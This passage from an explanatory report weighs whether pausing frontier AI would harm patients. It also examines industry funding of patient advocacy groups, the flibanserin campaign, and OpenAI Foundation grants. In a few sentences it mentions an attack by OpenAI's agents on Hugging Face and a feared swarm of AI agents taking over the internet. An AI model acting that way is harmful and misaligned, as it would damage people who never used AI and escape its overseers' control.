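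*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found that people who addressed the FDA's advisers at public hearings were consistently more likely to favour the drug under discussion if they had financial ties, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. An odds ratio of 3 means that if 78 per cent of speakers without ties support a drug (odds of about 3.5 to 1), about 91 per cent of speakers with ties do (odds of more than 10 to 1).

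The association looks weaker in a study that Rand and colleagues published in November 2025. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* reports that they examined 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 82 per cent favoured approval, and in 43 per cent the speaker disclosed a conflict of interest. Those speakers were 11 per cent more likely to support the drug. By a rough calculation, about 87 per cent of them supported it, compared with 78 per cent of the other speakers, which is an odds ratio of about 2.

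Money also does little to explain the views of the most enthusiastic speakers. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, 99 per cent wanted it approved. Many had taken it in a trial, so a company that paid for their trip to Washington had no need to change their minds. PharmaVoice reports that travel and lodging made up more than a third of the conflicts that speakers disclosed. As at the Avastin hearing, the bias comes mostly from who attends, because people whom the drug failed seldom make the trip. The FDA's advisers therefore hear from a sample even more one-sided than the Essure group, but biased in the opposite direction. Rand and colleagues did not measure whether the testimony affected votes or decisions.

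### The campaign for flibanserin

Researchers first tested flibanserin as an antidepressant. Its makers then sought approval to sell it as a treatment for low sexual desire in women, which the FDA refused in 2010 and 2013. Women who took it had about half an extra "sexually satisfying event" a month, according to Type Investigations (2016), and it could make them dizzy, or unconscious if they drank alcohol.

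Sprout Pharmaceuticals, which by then owned the drug, appealed in December 2013. Soon afterwards, representatives of eight women's groups, including the National Organization for Women, met Janet Woodcock at the FDA. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Advocates crusade for gender equality in treating sexual dysfunction* (2014) reported that women's groups launched a campaign called Even the Score in June 2014, with a website, a petition and supporters in Congress. The groups argued that men had 26 drugs for sexual problems and women had none, and accused the FDA of bias. The New View Campaign called these claims false in *Challenging the Medicalization of Sex*. A psychologist had started that network in 1999 because she feared drug companies would turn women's sexual problems into a market.

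Sprout had been involved from the beginning. Susan Scanlan, who chaired Even the Score, told The BMJ that the company had approached her before the 2013 rejection. A press release, Even the Score's *60 doctors and leading medical experts sign an open letter*, names Sprout and two other drug companies, Palatin and Trimel, among the campaign's 20 supporting organisations. The campaign's website disclosed its sponsors, but readers had to scroll past the logos of the non-profit members to find them, according to the National Center for Health Research, in *The ‘Grassroots Campaign’ for ‘Female Viagra’ Was Actually Funded by Its Manufacturer*.

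Sprout also approached the National Women's Health Network, which takes no industry money. The network declined, and its director, Cynthia Pearson, called the campaign a company operation "masquerading as a grassroots feminist movement" in The BMJ's 2015 feature. The National Consumers League joined the campaign. Its director, Sally Greenberg, said in BuzzFeed News's *How Big Pharma Used Feminism To Get The “Female Viagra” Approved* that the FDA might have an unconscious bias against women. The two organisations later took opposite sides over Makena.

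The FDA approved flibanserin in August 2015, with its most prominent warning. Susan Wood, a former head of the agency's women's health office, thought that officials had been afraid of looking sexist. But Sprout had also submitted new safety studies, and the FDA's advisers had voted 18–6 for approval, so nobody can say how much the campaign mattered. Two days after the approval, Sprout's owners sold the company for about $1 billion. The drug then sold badly, according to KFF Health News' *Is It A Feminist Right To Want More Sex?*

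Scanlan said that she took the post because she believed women were not getting fair treatment, and there is no reason to doubt her. Sprout found people who already believed something useful to it and helped them organise, so it did not need to persuade anyone to lie. A spokesperson's sincerity is therefore not evidence that a campaign is independent.

### How money can shape a movement without buying anyone

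A company can influence patient advocacy just by choosing which groups to pay. Suppose ten groups, each with one employee, cover a disease, and five support a new drug while five oppose it. The manufacturer gives each supportive group enough money to hire two more people. Those groups now employ 15 of the 20 people who write to regulators and speak at hearings, so the supportive share has risen from half to three-quarters without any group changing its opinion. If some of the unfunded groups then close, the share rises further. The limbic's *Patient groups may be influenced by pharma funding* describes a study of $34.5 million in payments to 230 Australian groups between 2013 and 2016. Most of the money went to groups for conditions with expensive drugs, such as cancer and multiple sclerosis, and the biggest sponsors tended to have drugs for those conditions under consideration.

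Grants can also set a group's agenda. *The challenge of sarcomas*, a paper by patient advocates, acknowledges that many sponsors would rather pay for a project than for rent and salaries. A company with a new drug has good reason to fund a campaign for earlier diagnosis, which would help patients and bring the company customers. But staff who spend the year on that campaign cannot work on home care or disability benefits, which companies may not offer to fund. In a Dutch survey that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed, 36 of 96 groups said companies had contacted them over the previous two years, on average 3.4 times each. The companies had asked them to pass on articles or promote drugs, and had offered to pay for awareness campaigns. The same number of groups had asked companies for support.

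Industry influence is hardest to detect when it keeps patient groups silent, especially about prices. A group may decide that complaining about a drug's price would do little good and lose it a grant. In 2016 the US government proposed changing how Medicare paid for drugs given in clinics, so that doctors would earn less from choosing expensive ones. The consumer group Public Citizen found that 110 of the 147 patient groups that opposed the plan, or 75 per cent, had taken industry money. But surveys usually find that most patient groups take such money, whatever their views. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, an earlier review, reported a median of 62 per cent in questionnaire studies and 75 per cent in studies of groups' websites. To show that funding was linked to opposition, Public Citizen would also have needed to count the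 funded groups among those that supported the plan or said nothing. Some patient groups have fought companies over price. Fabbri and colleagues give the example of HIV groups, which helped bring down the cost of treatment.

### What the groups say in reply

Patient groups answer that they wanted new drugs before any company paid them, and this is often true. People with ALS had their own reasons to want AMX0035, and a group that asked for faster approval for ten years before its first donation did not adopt that position for money. Groups also say that they keep donors out of their decisions. The Rheumatologist reported that, after McCoy's findings appeared, the president of the Arthritis Foundation told Reuters Health that its corporate partners "do not shape our agenda" and that it would not allow industry members on its board. The Crohn's & Colitis Foundation has an ethics committee to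 oversee its sponsors' involvement.

The sarcoma advocates also describe industry as the largest source of money for patient groups, and government grants as small where they exist. They think any group that wants steady influence has to accept company support. Fabbri and colleagues concede that industry may be the only source of income for some groups, and suggest small public grants as an alternative. The National Women's Health Network survives without company money, but it campaigns for women in general, and a group for a disease with 400 patients has far fewer people to ask for donations.

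These replies may be right for some groups and wrong for others. Every study Fabbri and colleagues reviewed was cross-sectional, meaning it looked at groups at one point in time. Such a study can show that funded groups hold different views, but not whether the funding or the views came first.

Researchers could learn more by following groups over several years. Suppose 40 per cent of groups support a company's position at the start. Support then rises to 70 per cent among groups that receive the company's money for the first time, and to 50 per cent among similar groups that receive none. The ten-point rise among the unfunded groups reflects other changes over those years, so the other 20 points would be a fair estimate of the money's effect, provided the company did not choose groups that were already moving towards its view. Researchers could also study what happens after a drug's patent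 expires, when the company has less reason to keep funding groups. If a group stops speaking up for the drug as soon as its grants end, its earlier enthusiasm probably depended on them.

A group that supports the approval of a drug its members want would take the same position with or without a sponsor's money. Outsiders can learn more about a sponsor's influence from disputes over price or over a rival's cheaper drug, because the sponsor and the patients want different things. Researchers could also survey a group's members and compare their answers with its public positions. A large gap would need explaining regardless of who funds the group.

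### What a reader can check

Readers can roughly estimate how much a group depends on company money by comparing its company donations with its total revenue. US charities publish their revenue in their tax returns, and just over half the groups in McCoy's sample disclosed the size of donations, usually as ranges. If a charity with revenue of $10 million lists three drug companies that each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, industry supplies between 3 and 7.5 per cent of its income. That charity could survive losing all three donors, but a group that gets half its money from one company could not survive losing that company. The same calculation would apply to grants from an AI developer. Fabbri and colleagues, replying to critics of their review, suggested that a group whose share of company funding nears 100 per cent may be a front created by its sponsor.

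Many groups use an open-ended top range, such as "more than $1 million", so the total can't be calculated. The companies' own lists of payments help, though these can be unreliable too. *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) compared groups' websites, their submissions to the public drug-assessment agency and the companies' disclosures, and found all three incomplete and inconsistent. Disclosure also depends on who asks. None of the patient groups funded by opioid makers disclosed this money to the CDC, but 20 of the 22 funded speakers in a study of the FDA's cancer-drug hearings declared theirs.

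Board seats are easier to check, since nearly all the large groups name their directors and about three-quarters also say where those directors work. Having a board member who is an executive at a company whose product the group campaigns for is a worse sign than a modest grant, because that person helps decide what the group says. A published rule that keeps such executives off the board is worth more than a general promise of independence.

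The most informative sign of a patient group's independence is a record of opposing a funder over a price, a safety problem or an approval. TAG opposed Roche in 1994, which showed that a patient group could ask a regulator to hold back a drug its own members might need. A new or very small group may never have had reason to oppose a funder. But if a group has taken a company's money through several price rises and a failed trial without objecting, readers have reason to suspect its independence, though not proof that it lacks it.

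## Whether slowing AI would cost patients' lives

If an AI pause delayed treatments that would save their members, patient groups would have good reason to oppose it even if no company had ever paid them. The strength of that reason depends on how much frontier AI would improve medicine, and how soon.

### The case for speed

The best-known forecast comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of somebody building "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this he meant a system that can design and direct experiments as well as analyse data.

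Amodei reasons that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are new ways of measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some could also have come much sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. At ten a year, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 discoveries, which would otherwise take biologists 50 to 100 years. Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take time and some must follow others.

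His forecast of September 2026, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, starts the clock now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most systematic argument against a long delay. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Critics often compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, he estimates, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it then raises average life expectancy if

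(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 97 per cent.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33 per cent. Bostrom also counts only people alive now, leaving future generations for later work. He says his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

Both men think some delay can be justified, and Amodei wants to slow down. When Bostrom assumes that the danger falls as safety research advances, waiting is often the best choice in his model, usually for months or a few years. He would prefer to move quickly until superintelligence is technically possible and then pause before releasing it, because researchers learn most about a system's safety once they can study the system itself.

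### Putting numbers on a delay

A rough estimate of what a pause would cost patients multiplies four terms:

deaths = yearly deaths from a disease × share that AI-driven advances would avert × years by which the pause delays them × part of the relevant AI progress that the pause stops

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills a million people a year and that AI-driven advances would eventually avert 10 per cent of those deaths. A pause would delay only half of these advances, by two years, because the other half come from specialised tools that it does not cover. The delay would result in 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 100,000 additional deaths.

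In the next table, one term changes at a time and the others stay at their central values. The ranges are also invented, but they roughly reflect how much reasonable people could disagree about each term.

| Term | Low | Central | High | Deaths from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths | 950,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 95,000 to 105,000 |
| Share averted | 1% | 10% | 50% | 10,000 to 500,000 |
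| Years of delay | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 12,500 to 200,000 |
| Part of AI progress stopped | 10% | 50% | 100% | 20,000 to 200,000 |

The share of deaths averted matters most, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. The estimated number of lives lost because of the pause ranges from about 240, with every term at its lowest value, to 2.1 million, with every term at its highest. Any single figure therefore mostly reflects an assumption about how much AI will do for medicine.

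Of the four terms, only the number of yearly deaths is well known. Cancer, for example, kills almost 10 million people a year worldwide, according to the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for safer technology. Estimating how many deaths a delay would cause requires multiplying that number by the other three terms, which people who argue for speed often leave out.

Counting deaths averted also exaggerates the benefit of weak drugs. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months. A drug that gives 1,000 people four extra months each adds about 330 years of life, while a cure that gives them 30 years each adds 30,000. An estimate that counts both as 1,000 deaths averted treats them as equal, so years of life are a better unit when the data are available.

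### What AI has done for patients so far

The strongest evidence of benefit by late 2026 concerns tools that hospitals already use for one task. *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (Newton, 2026) cites two large studies. At five hospitals, Johns Hopkins researchers used AI to monitor 590,736 patients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that kills quickly if treatment starts late. Among the patients it flagged, deaths from sepsis were 18.7 per cent lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. Radiologists using AI detected 29 per cent more cancers without more false alarms, and had 44 per cent less reading to do.

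Both results are encouraging, but neither shows what share of deaths AI averts. The sepsis alerts that clinicians confirmed quickly were not chosen at random. Staff may respond faster on well-run wards, where patients would do better anyway. The Swedish trial was randomised, but the result Newton reports is the number of cancers found, which is a surrogate for the outcomes women care about. Finding a small tumour early saves a woman's life only if the tumour would otherwise have killed her despite later treatment.

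AI has produced promising drug candidates, but as of October the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, and the FDA is due to decide on it early in 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Two earlier candidates failed, one in phase 1 and one in phase 2.

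Rentosertib has a better claim to the label, because AI both picked the protein that the drug attacks and designed the molecule. It is being tested as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and that existing drugs can slow but not reverse. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), patients on the highlighted dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start. This result comes from a short, mid-stage trial and was reported by the company that owns the drug. A 52-week phase 3 trial with 320 patients will test whether the benefit is real. It enrolled its first patients in September, and its lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions". The drug could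 therefore reach patients around 2030.

The evidence is thinnest for frontier models, the ones a pause would affect. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that her students used to write code to analyse medical data and now describe what they want in plain English. She reports that one of them recently made a medical discovery with AI's help. This saves researchers time, but it does not show how many patients will live longer. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has lost several relatives and friends to the disease, writes that AI was supposed to change cancer and so far has not.

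Safety problems have also made frontier models less useful to medicine. Pierson describes how Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026 but blocked it from answering most basic questions about biology, for fear that someone would use it to make biological weapons. For a time, a cancer researcher was better off with an older model. If a slowdown gave developers time to build safeguards that stopped terrorists without blocking cancer researchers, patients would regain some of the lost time.

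The low yield so far does not prove that the eventual yield will be low, because there would be few AI-made medicines in 2026 whether Amodei's forecast was right or wrong. Most of the AI systems he has in mind did not exist when today's candidate drugs entered the laboratory, and a drug takes years to reach patients even when everything goes well.

### Trials, data and biology

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, thinks the forecast is wrong because a lack of intelligence isn't what holds medicine back. Her employer published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so she is not neutral, but she is enthusiastic about AI built for particular medical tasks. She told the Center for Humane Technology that there are already more scientists than laboratory benches. By some estimates, medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the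 1950s, yet the number of new treatments approved has stayed roughly flat.

She also thinks people draw the wrong lesson from AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold succeeded because scientists around the world had spent decades recording the sequences and shapes of proteins in a single database. Nothing comparable exists for cancer, and the United States has no national collection of tumour genetics and scans that researchers can easily use together. More than 90 per cent of the treatments that work in mice fail in people, and reasoning about mice cannot supply the missing human data.

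Pierson compares cancer research with chess, where an AI system can play itself millions of times and see exactly what happens. Cancer researchers have a limited number of patients and cannot ethically experiment on them at will. She adds that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies.

Amodei anticipated much of this. He agrees that experiments on people can take years and that biological data are often poor, but he expects AI to produce better data by inventing new instruments and running more experiments. He gives little weight to the 73-day figure because he thinks progress depends on a few excellent ideas, not on the volume of published knowledge. He also argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The way trials are sized supports him, since a drug with a very large effect can be tested on far fewer patients.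 It took six months to show that ritonavir halved the death rate in advanced AIDS.

But ritonavir could do so because the people in that trial were close to death. If a drug is meant to prevent cancer or stop Alzheimer's disease at an early stage, researchers must wait for people in the comparison group to become ill, however good the drug is. Javorsky says that most trials in these diseases need to follow patients for five or six years. Amodei points to the covid vaccines, which reached the public in nine months, but covid symptoms appear within days of infection, and scientists had already worked on the vaccines' underlying technology for a decade. Amodei also hopes that AI will find laboratory models or simulations good enough to replace some human testing. Regulators would then have to decide whether to trust these models, as they once did with CD4 counts, and the record of surrogate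 endpoints suggests that they would need to check the models against what happens to patients.

Even Bostrom doubts that AI on the verge of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments would still have to go through long trials and then reach people around the world.

Slow trials do not necessarily reduce the harm a pause would do to patients. Suppose a drug needs eight years of testing. If a pause delays its discovery from 2028 to 2029, patients get it in 2037 instead of 2036. A shorter trial would make both dates earlier, but patients would still get the drug a year later because of the pause.

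Slowing AI would do patients less harm only if promising drugs are already waiting for trials. Suppose that hospitals can find enough patients for 100 trials a year, that 300 candidates are waiting, and that one in ten will succeed. Adding another 100 candidates of the same quality would produce no extra drugs, so patients would lose nothing from a pause that prevented them. If AI instead raised the success rate to one in five, the same 100 trials would yield 20 drugs a year instead of ten, and patients would lose ten drugs for each year that a pause delayed that improvement. Javorsky is right that AI cannot create more patients to fill trials, but it might reduce how many of them test drugs that were bound to fail.

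Some treatments fail for lack of buyers. Javorsky gives the example of new antibiotics, some of which AI helped to find. Doctors hold these drugs in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company sells too few to pay for the final trials. Faster discovery would not help until somebody agreed to pay for the drugs in another way. She also compares the more than $540 billion that companies planned to spend on superintelligence in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. But a pause would not move money from one to the other. Investors who could no longer fund data centres might put their money into something other than cancer research.

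The timing also affects which patients would lose from a pause. Drugs take an average of 8.5 years to go from laboratory discovery to approval, so one that AI discovers next year will come too late for almost everyone who now has a year to live. These patients could benefit sooner if they joined a trial or if AI found a new use for a drug already on sale. Apart from these cases, people who will fall ill in the 2030s have the most to lose from a pause.

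### How long the delay would be

Many of the delays that AI companies have proposed are short. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving AI. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, calls this offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, so the waits would total 84 days. In the invented example, a delay of that length would lead to about 11,500 deaths instead of 100,000. Even this is probably too high, because scientists could use each new model for medical research during the wait. But Häggström has a point, since a delay short enough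 to do patients almost no harm may also be too short for safety researchers to do much.

A longer pause might not delay treatments by its full length, because computer hardware and methods would continue to improve and AI might advance very quickly once the pause ended. Bostrom considers this sudden jump a danger, but it would shorten the wait for patients. He also warns that governments might keep extending a temporary pause until it becomes permanent. The delay in treatments, and the resulting harm to patients, would then have no obvious limit.

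### A case against slowing down, built on existing tools

Newton's November 2026 article in the trade magazine Medical Economics is a good example of how a pause can look more harmful than it would be. He begins with an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this "the baseline a slowdown would protect". He then describes the sepsis and mammography studies. He writes that the case for slowing down has no comparable evidence and rests only on a scenario.

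He does not estimate how many of the 795,000 AI would help, or how much of AI progress the pause would stop. For his examples, the sepsis system and the mammogram reader, it would stop almost none, because both already exist. Hospitals could keep using them, and their makers could keep improving them, while OpenAI and Anthropic trained no new frontier models. The same is true of most of the more than 1,500 medical devices with AI that the FDA has authorised.

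Newton partly concedes this. He says that if campaigners mean only frontier models, they should say so and write an exception for medicine themselves. Amodei had already named the frontier in the title of his September essay, and so had the employees who signed the open letter in July. Newton's demand for an explicit exception is still reasonable, because a carelessly written law could restrict more than intended. One way a pause could go wrong, according to Bostrom, is that its rules slow useful applications and do nothing about the real danger. A frontier pause would also affect hospitals if their tools came to depend on frontier models.

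His complaint about evidence applies to both sides. No randomised trial has shown that AI will end the world or that a superintelligence will cure cancer. If scenarios do not count as evidence, neither Amodei's warnings nor his forecast for medicine counts, and little remains of the case that a frontier pause would cause deaths. The warnings now also rest partly on a real event, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, though the catastrophe that Amodei fears from more capable agents is still a prediction.

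Newton discloses that he runs a company that assembles patients' medical records from different hospitals. Broad restrictions on AI in medicine could hurt such a business. His interest does not make his studies less sound, and he acknowledges failures, agreeing that hospitals were right to scale back AI systems that flooded nurses with faulty alerts. But he is a company head writing about what patients would lose, and he cites no patient who opposes a slowdown.

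### Risk to oneself and risk to others

As the access calculation assumed, a patient who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk, and other patients can refuse it. Individuals cannot opt out of the risks of frontier AI in the same way. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, and such an attack would harm people who had never used AI.

In Bostrom's framework, people's interests could diverge sharply depending on how likely they are to die soon. Suppose that releasing superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone but would otherwise cure every disease at once, and that a year of safety work would halve the risk. A person with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the next year has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy the cures if the release happens now, and about an 88 per cent chance (0.975 × 0.9) if everyone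 waits, so that person should want to wait. For a patient with a 50 per cent chance of dying within the year, waiting reduces the chance from 80 per cent to 45 per cent. That patient should want the release now, even if the extra year would remove the danger completely.

Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist and writes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier release date. He thinks there is a case for giving their interests extra weight because they are worse off. However, the dying patient's preference in this example depends on cures arriving immediately. If they took eight years, a patient with the same yearly chance of dying would have about a 1 in 250 chance of living to receive them. Waiting would then be the better choice, because an early release would offer that patient very little benefit and would still put their remaining months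 of life at risk.

People who are ill also care about more than their own survival. A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end, and that adding up life-years leaves this out. Bostrom's paper discusses grandparents who would accept a later date for superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this preference out.

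Pierson has a strong personal reason to want faster AI progress. She learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that greatly increases the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45, and Pierson, now 35, has just had her ovaries removed. The researcher Amodei helped her enter the field. She still hopes that new frontier models will be delayed, partly because she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it. She says she would cheer for more powerful AI if its only effect were a cure, but she objects that its effects reach far beyond cancer and that society is moving too quickly to make sure they are good.

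Her view shows that someone at serious risk of cancer need not oppose a slowdown, though she is one professor of computer science and cannot speak for other patients. Häggström objects as someone on whom others would impose the risk, noting in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and that Amodei's decisions affect his chances of reaching 65.

Pausing AI and continuing to develop it would both expose people to risks they did not choose. A woman who develops a fatal cancer in 2035 and dies waiting for a treatment will have had no more say in a pause than Häggström has in the race to build superintelligence. Lack of consent therefore does not settle which policy is better, and the size of the two risks still matters.

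In the invented example, a pause led to 100,000 deaths. Since about 8 billion people are alive, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 1 in 80,000. The required reduction is larger under far more optimistic assumptions about medicine. About 62 million people die each year, and if AI could prevent half of those deaths, a two-year halt to all the relevant progress would lead to 62 million deaths. The pause would then need to reduce the risk by about 1 in 130, or 0.8 percentage points.

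Under either set of assumptions, someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent and thinks that two years of work would cut it by a quarter should accept the pause, while someone who thinks the danger is negligible should reject it. Nobody can measure these probabilities the way a trial measures a drug's side effects, and a pause could even increase the danger if it gave less careful developers the lead. The disagreement over whether patients would be better off is therefore less about medicine than about how much a delay would reduce the danger.

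Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two would help a great deal now, because researchers can use current models to learn how AI systems go wrong. Bostrom expects a pause to help most later, once superintelligence is within reach, and would base its length on the results of safety tests. Developers would release the system quickly if the tests went well and hold it back if it kept failing. Patients who wait for a confirmatory trial at least learn whether the drug works, and a pause like Bostrom's would likewise give them evidence about whether the system is safe. A fixed delay could end before anybody knew whether it was.

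## Patient groups, AI companies and the dispute over AI rules

No patient group is known to have taken a position for or against an AI pause, though a small one among the thousands that exist may have done so unnoticed. The larger groups that have commented on AI have discussed the tools that doctors and insurers use, not whether companies should build more powerful models. AI developers have begun to fund research into patients' diseases, and opponents of AI regulation have begun to use patients in their arguments.

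### What the groups have said

The National Health Council, an American umbrella body with more than 180 members, has made the fullest statements. Its core members are patient organisations, but drug companies and bodies representing insurers also belong. When a House committee held a hearing on AI in health care in September 2025, the council complained that no witness directly represented patients, and sent written testimony. Its *Statement for the Record* (2025) welcomes AI that reads scans more accurately or speeds up research, and asks that AI support the judgement of patients and clinicians without replacing it.

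The National Health Council had already written to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, in its *NHC Response to NIH RFI on AI Strategy* (2025). Its *Policy & Advocacy Leadership (2024–2025)*, a page addressed to "technology partners", summarises that letter and the council's other requests. The leaders of two large disease charities have spoken about particular projects. NORD's chief executive did so in a joint announcement with the AI company OpenEvidence (NORD and OpenEvidence, 2026), and Dawan Africa (2026) quoted the president of the Alzheimer's Association on a set of research grants.

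| Body | Date | Issue | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Council | July 2025 | Federal research on AI | Make patients partners in the research, reduce bias, and require openness about AI tools that patients use |
| National Health Council | September 2025 | AI in health care | Hopeful about diagnosis and research; worried about automated refusals of coverage, bias, errors and weaker privacy |
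| National Health Council | 2024–25 | Insurers' algorithms | Make them fair and transparent, and never let them reduce patients' access to care |
| NORD | March 2026 | AI summaries of rare diseases | In favour, with review by experts |
| Alzheimer's Association | April 2026 | AI research on Alzheimer's disease | In favour of investment that combines speed and rigour |

Groups outside the United States have raised similar concerns. *New Principle for Ethical Collaboration in Health*, from the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations, promotes an ethical principle for the use of health data and technology. Belgium's National High Council for Persons with Disabilities, which is an advisory body and not a patient group, wants a central system for validating medical AI and wants the doctor-patient relationship to remain "human-to-human", according to The Brussels Times' *Using AI in healthcare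 exposes patients to risks, report warns*.

Trump and much of the AI industry want federal rules to replace state AI laws. None of these statements supports or opposes that either, although the National Health Council asks that new policies not undermine "existing protections". Its members have a practical interest in the outcome, because a broadly worded federal law could override state protections for patients. California, for example, has since 2025 barred health insurers from letting software alone decide that a treatment is not medically necessary.

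As a hypothetical example of the council's worry about insurers, suppose that an insurer's software refuses 10,000 requests for treatment a year and is wrong about 2,000 of them. If one patient in ten appeals, and every justified appeal succeeds, 1,800 people still go without treatment that their insurance should have covered. An AI pause would not help them, because the insurer could keep using its existing software. Complaints like this give patient groups a reason to want rules on how insurers and hospitals use AI, but hardly any reason to want frontier models to arrive more slowly.

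Privacy is an issue that involves the frontier developers more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI let all eligible adults in the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT, according to Becker's Hospital Review. US medical-privacy law generally covers hospitals and insurers, but not apps that patients give their own records to. A patient group could therefore be in dispute with OpenAI over data while welcoming its research funding.

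### What OpenAI's foundation has paid for

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the largest new source of money. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in the life sciences, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", or preparing society for AI's dangers. This investment is the start of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience.

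Its first medical programme concerns Alzheimer's disease. Trefethen (2026) explains in *AI for Alzheimer's* that scientists will expose small laboratory-grown models of the brain to different combinations of genetic and environmental risks, and train AI on the results to find which causes are worth targeting. Other scientists will design drugs with AI, look for signs of the disease in blood, and test cheap existing treatments that no company has a reason to study. Local News Matters reported that the University of California, San Francisco, and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, were two of the six recipients.

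The second programme pays for data that any researcher can use. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes one project to measure how the body absorbs and distributes potential drugs, and another to record how patients' immune systems respond to the proteins on their tumours. A third, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish companies' files on drugs they have abandoned, including their correspondence with the FDA. Most of this material never appears in scientific papers, so another company may unknowingly repeat a failure.

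The foundation also runs a smaller fund for community organisations. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of about $195,000 each, with no restrictions on how they spent it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) announced a second round of $9.5 million, mostly for health. One recipient helps poor patients get their hospital bills cancelled, and another texts them health information.

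| Source and date | Recipient | Kind of body | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, April 2026 | Six research institutions | Universities, hospitals and research non-profits | Over $100 million in total | Alzheimer's research |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Every Cure | Drug-repurposing charity | Part of $9.5 million | Finding new uses for existing drugs |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Manton Center, Boston Children's Hospital | Hospital research centre | Part of the same $9.5 million | AI help in diagnosing rare diseases |
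| OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 | University of North Carolina, OpenADMET, CTD Commons and others | Universities and non-profits | Over $125 million in total | Public scientific data |
| OpenEvidence, March 2026 | NORD | Patient group | No payment disclosed | Rare-disease summaries |

The foundation has not said how much each institution received. It named no patient group among its partners on Alzheimer's disease. Its announcements mention no conditions on what recipients may say about AI policy, though grant agreements can contain unannounced terms. The stated conditions concern the work itself; for example, researchers in the data programme are to make their results broadly available while protecting patients' privacy.

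The Alzheimer's Association welcomed the research grants, though it was not a named recipient. Its president, Joanne Pike, said that "every day matters" and that the initiative meant hope for millions of people. Her praise is weak evidence of influence, because a charity dedicated to ending Alzheimer's disease could hardly object to $100 million for studying it. The sum is also very large by the Association's standards. In January, the Alzheimer's Association (2026) announced a little over $11 million for new treatments through Part the Cloud, a programme that has raised about $90 million since it began. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation's New Alzheimer's Effort* noted that money speeds up medical research, which is true even if AI does not speed it up.

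Large grants to scientists could still affect patient groups indirectly. Charities rely on researchers to tell them which work is promising. If a pause threatened projects that OpenAI pays for, the scientists running them would have good reason to warn the charities they advise, and they might well be right. Nobody has reported this happening.

### The recipients closest to patients

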